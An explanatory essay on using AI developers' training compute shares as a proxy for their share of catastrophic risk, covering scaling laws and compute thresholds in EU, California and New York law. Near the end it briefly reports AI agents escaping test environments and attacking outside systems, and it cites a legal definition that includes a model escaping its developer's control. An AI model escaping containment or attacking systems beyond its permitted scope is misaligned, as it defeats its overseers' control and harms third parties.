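# Training compute share as a measure of an AI developer's contribution to catastrophic risk

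## What does it mean to measure a developer's share of risk by its training compute?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and one way to estimate how much each contributes to the total risk of an AI catastrophe is by its share of training compute. By this measure, a company that uses 30 percent of the training compute accounts for 30 percent of the risk.

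Training compute serves as a proxy for how much each AI company adds to the probability of a disaster, which nobody can observe directly. There is no series of past catastrophes from which to work out rates, and a future one might have several causes at once, such as one company's model, a technique that another company published, and competition that made both of them hurry. Outsiders can, however, estimate at least roughly how much computation each company uses for training.

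Writers use "catastrophic risk" for disasters of very different sizes, up to human extinction. A fairly low bar appears in California's Senate Bill 53, a law on advanced AI whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation. There the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

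- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

"Materially contribute" is a yes-or-no test, so once a developer meets it, the size of its contribution does not matter to the definition.

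One practical reason to measure the size of a developer's contribution is to judge its responsibility. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators. Even assuming that companies and governments adopted cost-effective mitigations, the experts gave five of 24 risks a more than 10 percent probability of a catastrophic outcome. But these answers give roughly a total for developers as a group, with no way to divide it between one company and its rivals.

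Another reason to measure developers' shares of risk is to divide financial liability. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites economic analyses in which developers tend to be the parties who can avoid harm most cheaply, which suggests that they should carry more of the liability. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes a model based on the American Superfund scheme for cleaning up polluted sites, which it describes as making each contributor liable for its share unless the contributor can show otherwise. In the paper's example, one company provides data, a second trains the model, a third fine-tunes it, a fourth deploys it, and a user causes harm. Proving each party's proportional contribution is difficult in this case, and compute share does not help because it only divides risk among the companies that train models.

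Finally, regulators have limited staff and must decide which developers to examine first. The California legislature also declared that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", a standard that is hard to apply without some idea of that scale.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper on the use of compute in regulation, Heim and Koessler (2024) warn against confusing the total number of operations with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. In a week at that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

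A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. One form of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure adjusts its parameters according to a score. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

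Two rules of thumb give the compute for most of this. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set both out. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. In training, the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass, or another 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, and for D tokens:

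training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion FLOP, or 1.7 × 10²⁴. Running it takes 2 × 8 billion, or 16 billion, FLOP per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, a hundred-billionth of the training compute. But a popular model processes a great many tokens, so the total compute for running it can be far larger than the figure for one answer suggests. Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, so the two totals are equal once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, which is 108 trillion for Qwen3-8B.

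Both rules apply to reinforcement learning, because the model first generates attempts and then learns from them. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) counts 2N for every token the model generates, including discarded attempts, plus 6N for every token in the batches kept for training. If an 8-billion-parameter model generated 1 trillion tokens and then trained on half a trillion, it would use 1.6 × 10²² operations for generation and 2.4 × 10²² for training.

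The rules hold up well against more careful counts. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, 6 × N × D gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The simple rule gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ and a detailed calculation 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 percent. The gap comes mostly from operations that grow with the length of the text, which the simple rule leaves out, so it would widen for a model trained mainly on very long documents. A more important adjustment applies to the many recent models that are mixtures of experts. They use only some of their parameters for any given token, so N must be the number of active parameters, not the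 total.

If developers treat N and D as trade secrets, outsiders can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed achieved. *Estimation*, a methods page by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of OpenAI's Image GPT. Its training took 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second, which comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP at an assumed 30 percent of peak. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which hardware estimates usually agreed with those based on N and D, and differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some inputs.

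### From compute to a share

If C_i is the compute of developer i, its compute share is its own compute divided by the compute of every developer in the comparison:

$$s_i = \frac{C_i}{\sum_j C_j}$$

Imagine three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, that have each trained one model.

| Developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
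| Alder | 1 trillion | 50 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 62.5% |
| Birch | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 25% |
| Cedar | 250 billion | 40 trillion | 0.6 × 10²⁶ | 12.5% |
| Total | | | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

A developer's share of training compute can fall even when its own compute stays the same or grows. If a fourth company trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Alder's share drops from 62.5 to 50 percent. If instead Alder doubles its compute while Birch and Cedar each quadruple theirs, Alder's share falls to about 45 percent, even though its training run is twice as large and its model presumably more dangerous. A falling share is therefore no evidence that a developer has become safer. The share only measures the developer's compute relative to the others', so estimating how much danger the developer adds also requires an estimate of the total risk.

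Overstating every developer's compute by a factor of two leaves their shares correct, because the factor cancels. But an error in the estimate for only one developer makes every developer's share wrong.

The formula also does not specify which compute C should include. The table counts only final training runs, not the experiments that came before them. Epoch AI (2026) estimates the total computing power available to each of the largest American developers for research, training and inference. A company that runs many experiments or serves many users would have a different share on that basis.

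A developer's share also adds up the compute used to train all its models. Ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each count as much as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, though few people would expect the smaller models to do what the large one can.

### Filter, ranking and share

People who say that compute "tracks" or "indicates" risk can mean at least three things, and these need very different amounts of evidence.

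The weakest claim, the filter claim, is that compute identifies which developers need scrutiny. It requires only that models below some threshold are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that models above it are examined more closely. Mistakes are then tolerable, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold just has to do some paperwork and tests. The compute thresholds in existing laws rest largely on this reasoning. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover Alder and Birch but not Cedar, while the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ would cover all three.

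Heim and Koessler make a detailed case for using training compute in regulation, but only as an "initial filter". They argue that compute correlates with a model's loss (its prediction error), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, though each correlation is imperfect. Regulators can measure compute cheaply and before training starts, whereas better indicators of risk, such as tests of what a model can do, are harder to measure and come later. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes much the same argument and calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" that should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, also describes compute thresholds as an initial filter. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that compute should set a minimum for how strictly a system is treated,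 but never a maximum, because the link between compute and capability changes as training methods improve.

The ranking claim is stronger. It holds that a developer with more compute contributes more risk than a developer with less, so Alder would be more dangerous than Birch, and Birch more dangerous than Cedar. For this to be true, the other things that affect risk must either be similar across developers or matter less than compute does. But Heim and Koessler point out that some high-compute models may be of little concern while some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and that much depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can withstand an attack. If Cedar released its model with no safeguards and Alder kept its own closely guarded, Cedar might well be the more dangerous of the two. Each such reversal is an error in a ranking, though a filter can still work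 with a few of them if they lie above the line.

The share claim is that a developer's share of training compute equals its share of the risk. Anyone dividing costs or liability by compute would need this claim. It requires risk to be proportional to compute, with the same risk per FLOP for every developer, so ranking developers correctly by risk is not enough.

The total risk must also be divisible into shares that add up to it, and it isn't obvious that it can be. Suppose that Alder and Birch each had an independent 50 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 75 percent, and stopping either company would lower it by 25 points. The two reductions account for 50 of the 75 points, and the other 25 belong to neither company alone. This overlap is a serious problem only if the risks are large. With chances of 1 percent each, it is only a hundredth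 of a percentage point. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk over time, contains a theorem about a similar division, among the components of one system's risk rather than among companies. The components' shares sum exactly to one if the total varies smoothly and scales in step with its components, so that doubling all of them doubles the total. The paper describes this scaling condition as a modelling assumption, not a universal property of AI risk. A probability cannot always satisfy it, since a 60 percent chance cannot double. Compute shares sum to one whatever the risks are like, because of how they are calculated.

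Evidence for the filter claim therefore does not establish the share claim, even if compute ranks developers perfectly by risk. If risk were proportional to compute, Alder's share of the risk would equal its compute share, 62.5 percent. If risk grew with the square of compute, Alder's share would be 83 percent, and if it grew with the square root, 48 percent. In all three cases the largest run is the most dangerous and the order of risk is Alder, Birch, Cedar, so a regulator who had confirmed both facts would still not know what percentage to bill Alder.

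## Why would training compute track catastrophic risk at all?

The argument for using training compute as a proxy for catastrophic risk has three steps. More compute reduces a model's prediction error, lower error makes the model more capable, and some capabilities, such as helping to design a pathogen or breaking into critical computer systems, make a catastrophe possible. The evidence is strong for the first step and weaker for the other two.

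### From compute to prediction error

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. The loss is lower when the model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

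In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained many small models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss fell along a simple curve as compute grew:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here C is the training compute, spent as efficiently as possible, and C_c is a constant. Because this is a power law, multiplying the compute by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount, which the exponent determines. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, a fall of 11 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The returns diminish steeply but very regularly. The curve held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues noted, however, that the curve would have to flatten out before the loss reached zero.

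Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that flattening into their formula. They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data, and the exponents α and β say how fast each shrinks.

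The published values for this formula were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and refitted the formula to them. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published values less accurate. Their corrected values are 1.82 for E, 0.35 for α and 0.37 for β.

Hoffmann and colleagues' main model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of about 1.97, only 0.16 above the floor. Ten times the compute, divided evenly between a larger model and more data, would remove a third of that 0.16 but lower the total loss by only about 3 percent. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token (the geometric mean) would rise from 13.9 to 14.6 percent, and it could never exceed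 16.2 percent. For a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the same increase in compute would lower the loss by nearly 10 percent, close to Kaplan and colleagues' figure. The two laws therefore roughly agree on small models but diverge as the loss approaches the floor.

They also disagreed about how to use the compute, which matters more for a compute share. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model about 5.4 times larger and used 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters but far less data. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tests. It also outperformed Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training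 tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, that model took 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, against 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, so ranking the two by compute would have put the weaker model first.

Later work has mostly supported Hoffmann and colleagues. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed their guidance and reviewed explanations for Kaplan and colleagues' earlier result. One is that Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which make up a larger share of small models. Another is that they did not adjust training settings to model size.

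But developers now often deliberately depart from this guidance, because a small model is cheaper to run. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while Qwen3-8B, the small open model with 36 trillion training tokens, was trained on 4,500. By the corrected formula, a model with a balanced split between parameters and training tokens could have reached the same loss with about a tenth of the compute, though this extrapolates well beyond the data used to fit the formula. So even with identical training methods, a FLOP can lower the loss much more in one company's model than in another's.

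The meaning of "scaling" has also broadened. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that the industry first used the word for parameters and data, and later extended it to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Clear scaling laws exist only for the original case, in which the developer varies model size and the amount of data and measures the loss on the same kind of text. These laws don't directly predict what a model can do.

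### From prediction error to danger

Even a 3 percent improvement in the loss may matter, because small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 1.3 percent lower than Gopher's, yet it scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, which was more than 7 points above Gopher. Small gains might add up partly because many tasks need a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish a 20-step task in 12 percent of attempts. Raising its accuracy on each step to 99 percent would raise that figure to 82 percent.

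The same pattern appears over larger gaps. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* puts the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so each model took roughly 70 times as much as the one before. The essay treats this as a sign of inefficiency, since in most fields 70 times the resources should produce more than a perceptible improvement. But the figures also give some support to using compute as a proxy, because each increase in compute came with an obvious increase in ability.

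Predicting which abilities will arrive, and when, is much harder. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate a weak claim, that error falls as a power law of compute, from a strong one, that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. The weak claim is testable, but they argue that the strong one is not, because it does not predict exactly which abilities will emerge or when. Catastrophic risk depends on those abilities, so a regulator who knows that a model's loss is 1.92 still does not know whether the model can help someone make a virus.

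Heim and Koessler also acknowledge that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although on some of these, performance improved again with still larger models. They add that abilities can seem to appear suddenly because the test is all-or-nothing, for example when a maths problem earns a point only for exactly the right answer.

Heim and Koessler support the final step, from ability to risk, with an argument rather than a measurement. People can misuse a more capable model for more dangerous purposes, and the model can do more damage if it pursues goals that its developer did not intend. People will also use it more widely and rely on it more, so its failures will do more harm. But Heim and Koessler also note that more capable models may be more accurate and harder to trick, which lowers the risk of failure, and that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

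A more modest version of the argument avoids some of these difficulties. Transformer's 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* focuses on "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models don't have yet but may soon acquire. These abilities will probably appear first in the most advanced models, and until then the most advanced language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. This argument doesn't require knowing how much risk a given amount of compute brings, or which ability to worry about. It is a good reason to examine the largest models first, and I think it is the best argument for the proxy.

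### Why regulators might prefer compute to better measures

Heim and Koessler stress that training compute is cheap to measure and can be known before training starts, so a developer can protect the model against theft during the run. The number of users, by contrast, is unknown until after release.

Outsiders can also check the figure, since a cloud company can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Compute is hard to game as well, because a developer using the same methods cannot cut it without making the model worse, whereas it might adjust its score on a particular benchmark without changing much else. Better methods weaken the link between compute and model quality over time, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary technical progress, not evasion.

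Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more, so a compute threshold spares small developers without a special exemption. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing costs about $7 million for a 10²⁵ FLOP run and $70 million for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. They call the rental price behind these 2024 figures optimistic, and the figures exclude staff and experiments.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues against relying on tests alone because no set of tests can cover every risk an advanced system might pose. A compute threshold can bring a model to a regulator's attention even if nobody has yet thought of the right test.

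Compute is still only a rough proxy for risk, and Heim and Koessler argue that the rougher a proxy is, the lighter and more provisional the duties based on it should be. They compare compute thresholds to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full risk assessment. Crossing a compute threshold should likewise lead to notification, testing and perhaps precautions that the developer may drop if they prove unnecessary. It should not by itself determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs.

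They also say that tort and criminal law, which deal with harm after it happens, should not depend on compute thresholds at all. Dividing liability by compute share would rely on compute even more than a threshold does, because compute would determine how much each company paid.

### Hooker's objection

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) doubts that compute works even as a filter. She calls its relationship to risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects thresholds in their present form to fail. She does not deny that scale has improved models, but cleaner data, further training on instructions and better architectures also improve them, often with little extra compute. The improvement from each FLOP therefore keeps changing.

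Her most striking evidence comes from a public leaderboard of open models. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters. Over two years, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameters, not compute. Qwen3-8B has about one twenty-second as many parameters as GPT-3, but its training took more than five times the compute. A small model that beats a large one may simply have been trained on much more text. The leaderboard shows that parameter count is a poor guide to ability, but it doesn't show how often a model trained with less compute beats one trained with more.

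Hooker is more persuasive on prediction. Researchers have a poor record of forecasting which abilities will appear at which scale, and she finds that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over some other number. She also warns that the rules are so vague about how to count FLOP that developers could exploit the gaps. She prefers a threshold that moves with each year's models and combines compute with several other measures.

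In the same month, Cohere, where Hooker then led a research group, published *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers. It repeats much of her evidence, so it adds little independent support. Cohere also develops language models and has a commercial interest in which models regulators examine. The primer stresses more than Hooker does that a model's risk depends on its training data, the setting in which people use it and the work done to make it safe, as well as on its ability. It warns that thresholds could draw scrutiny towards large models that are no more dangerous than smaller ones.

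Cohere contrasts compute with thresholds for low birth weight and aircraft collision risk, where it sees a clear and "direct or linear" relation between the measure and the harm. Cohere was objecting to compute thresholds, but the objection is stronger against compute share because, unlike a threshold used as a filter, a share requires a linear relation.

Hooker has since left Cohere, as MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism* notes in discussing her later essay *On the slow death of scaling*.

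### The replies

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises real problems but misjudges what thresholds are for and how existing rules use them. The Transformer essay, which develops the same answer, concedes that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones and that compute is an imperfect proxy. It calls it "foolish" to let compute alone decide whether a company may release a model. It proposes instead that developers test every model above a threshold for dangerous abilities, and that regulators then impose restrictions only on the basis of the results.

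The essay's main argument is that without a threshold, every developer would have to run expensive tests on every new model, which large companies could afford but many startups could not. Testing every model might catch a few dangerous ones that a threshold would miss, but it would require thousands of tests on models that were never likely to be dangerous. Other criteria for choosing which models to test, such as the number of users or the money spent, track performance less well, and many are available only after release.

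One of the essay's premises has since weakened. A later Transformer article reports an estimate by Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, partly because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. A compute threshold can still work as a filter if it is low enough to catch both models. But if shares were calculated from each company's latest pre-training run, OpenAI's apparent contribution to risk would have fallen when it released GPT-5, other things being equal.

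Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also concede that compute can be a poor proxy. Their defence of using it depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by making them register a model or document their risk assessments. A government that knows little about the risks may have reason to delay substantive rules, but it has reason to adopt process rules sooner because they produce the missing information.

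Casper and colleagues consider the unnecessary paperwork caused by a badly placed registration threshold negligible compared with the risks at stake. For substantive rules, they suggest that compute or cost may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate AI systems well. Even then, the threshold determines which systems a rule covers without measuring how much of the total risk each developer creates.

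The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators could treat training compute as a proxy for how much risk a system poses, even where no law sets a threshold. But assessing one system's risk does not establish each company's share of the total risk.

Neither the Transformer essay nor Casper and colleagues attempt that division, and their arguments would not support it. Both treat two developers above the threshold alike, even if one used ten times as much compute as the other, until tests or documents reveal a difference. Both also rely on mistakes doing little harm, which is not true of mistakes in a share. If a liability scheme sets one company's share 10 percentage points too high, its competitors together pay 10 points too little, and no later test corrects the error.

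## How do laws use training compute, and do any of them measure shares?

Laws use training compute to decide which models or developers a rule covers. Each law sets a threshold for the compute used in a training run. None of the laws described below adds up all developers' compute or calculates each developer's share.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A general-purpose model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model meets this test once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was still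 the threshold in October 2026.

The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act provides for both errors. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold. The European Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
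- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on benchmarks and other tests of ability;
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

Training compute is only one of the seven. The last two concern how widely people use a model, which affects how much harm it could do but has no fixed relation to its training compute.

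In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on applying these rules. Rijo reports that they treat a model that generates text, images or video as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. They also require a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU counts compute cumulatively. The Institute for Law & AI quotes the Act as including in the total all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", among them pre-training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and generating artificial training data.

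Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model also takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For example, if Alder trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Birch would become responsible for its own version after adding more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Of these rules, this one comes closest to measuring a compute share, because it divides one company's compute by another's. But it compares only two companies on one model, and the ratio only determines whether the duties apply, so they don't increase in proportion to the compute Birch adds.

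### The United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order therefore treated the same amount of compute as more worrying in biology than in other fields, whereas a compute share counts every operation equally. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

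California's first attempt at a similar law, Senate Bill 1047, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, along with a training cost of more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model, whatever the size of the original. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it targeted all large models regardless of their risk, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025). The experts he then asked for advice agreed that regulators should consider more than size. Their June 2025 report suggested evaluating a model's risk and its "downstream footprint", meaning its effects once people use it.

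Even so, the law that followed, Senate Bill 53, again uses a compute threshold. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025 and presented it as building on the experts' report (Governor of California, 2025). SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

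The revenue test determines which frontier developers have additional duties. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

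New York's RAISE Act now has almost the same scope. Rijo reports that the amended version, signed in March 2026, adopts both the 10²⁶ threshold and the $500 million revenue test. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 defined a large developer partly by whether it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. That test, which the revenue test replaced, at least added up a company's compute across several models, as a compute share does.

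Illinois also has a law similar to California's, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists the Illinois measure, SB 315, among the transparency laws it has supported. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, helps explain why the state laws are similar. It finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

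| Rule | Compute threshold | Further test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None, but other criteria can bring in smaller models | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological data) | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
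| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect January 2027 |

California may soon change its rules again. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, Newsom asked for new recommendations, which the state published in November 2026. The main ones are independent safety testing, emergency shutdowns and limits on using AI to design its own successors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). None of these concerns the 10²⁶ threshold. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

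### The same duties at ten times the compute

Under SB 53, a developer with a model trained on 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations has the same duties as one with a model trained on 10²⁷, nine times as much compute, provided that both pass the revenue test. Both file the same kinds of report by the same deadlines. The EU has two thresholds, at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, but its duties also stay the same as compute rises above the second. These laws therefore depend only on the filter claim, not on the ranking or share claims.

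A developer can also have the largest compute share without being covered by a law. Of the three imaginary developers, only Cedar's model, at 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, falls below SB 53's threshold. If Cedar trained ten such models, its total would be 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice Alder's, and its share would be the largest of the three. SB 53 would still not cover it because no single model exceeds the threshold.

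The law's method seems better for identifying a dangerous model than adding up the ten, because a dangerous ability belongs to a particular model. But the method doesn't help compare whole companies.

The revenue tests move the laws even further from measuring risk. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, and perhaps how widely people use its products. But a well-funded laboratory that has not sold anything yet could train a very dangerous model and still avoid SB 53's heavier duties.

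Penalties don't depend on compute share either. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation by a large frontier developer, regardless of how large its models are. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a large company depends on its sales. A company with half of the industry's compute and a tenth of the industry's revenue would face a much lower maximum than if fines were based on compute share.

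The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a court could use training compute as an indicator of whether harm from a model was foreseeable. Foreseeability helps decide whether a company is liable at all. If a court found two developers liable for the same disaster, it would still need some other basis for dividing the damages between them.

California's November recommendations contain two ideas that look closer to a compute charge or a compute share. One is a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors, which would help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. But the surcharge would depend on the cost of auditing, not on training compute. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also reports the other idea, which would make developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. If every large developer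 published that figure, outsiders could calculate each one's share of the total. This share would cover only one activity, though arguably a particularly risky one, and the recommendation attaches no duty or payment to the amount.

### How many models the thresholds catch

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will have exceeded the two main thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, by the end of 2028. When the forecast was published in April 2025, about 30 models had exceeded the lower threshold and about two had exceeded the higher one. The median forecasts are 165 models for the lower threshold (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 for the higher one (45 to 148).

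The forecast implies that the choice between the two thresholds will matter less over time. In 2025 the EU's threshold covered about 15 times as many models as a 10²⁶ threshold would have. By the end of 2028, according to the forecast's median figures, it would cover only about twice as many.

The latest count, from June 2025, came only two months after the forecast, so it isn't much of a test. Rijo cites an Epoch AI figure of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers, beginning with GPT-4 in March 2023. That is an average of about 15 new models a year. Reaching 165 by the end of 2028 would take about 38 a year, roughly two and a half times that pace, which is possible if training budgets keep growing. The count leaves out undisclosed models, though a law could still apply to them.

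Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. A threshold set at a tenth of that run would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would keep the regulator's workload roughly constant. But it shares a weakness with compute share, since a model's status would depend on what other companies do. If Alder trained a new model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10²⁶, and models like Birch's and Cedar's would fall below it without having become any safer.

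### What experts think of compute thresholds

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts to rate 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They invited 379 people, most of them from a network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, and 166 took part. The results reveal more support for the filter claim than for anything stronger:

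| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should not be used alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| A developer that exceeds one should carry out further risk assessments | 0.97 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
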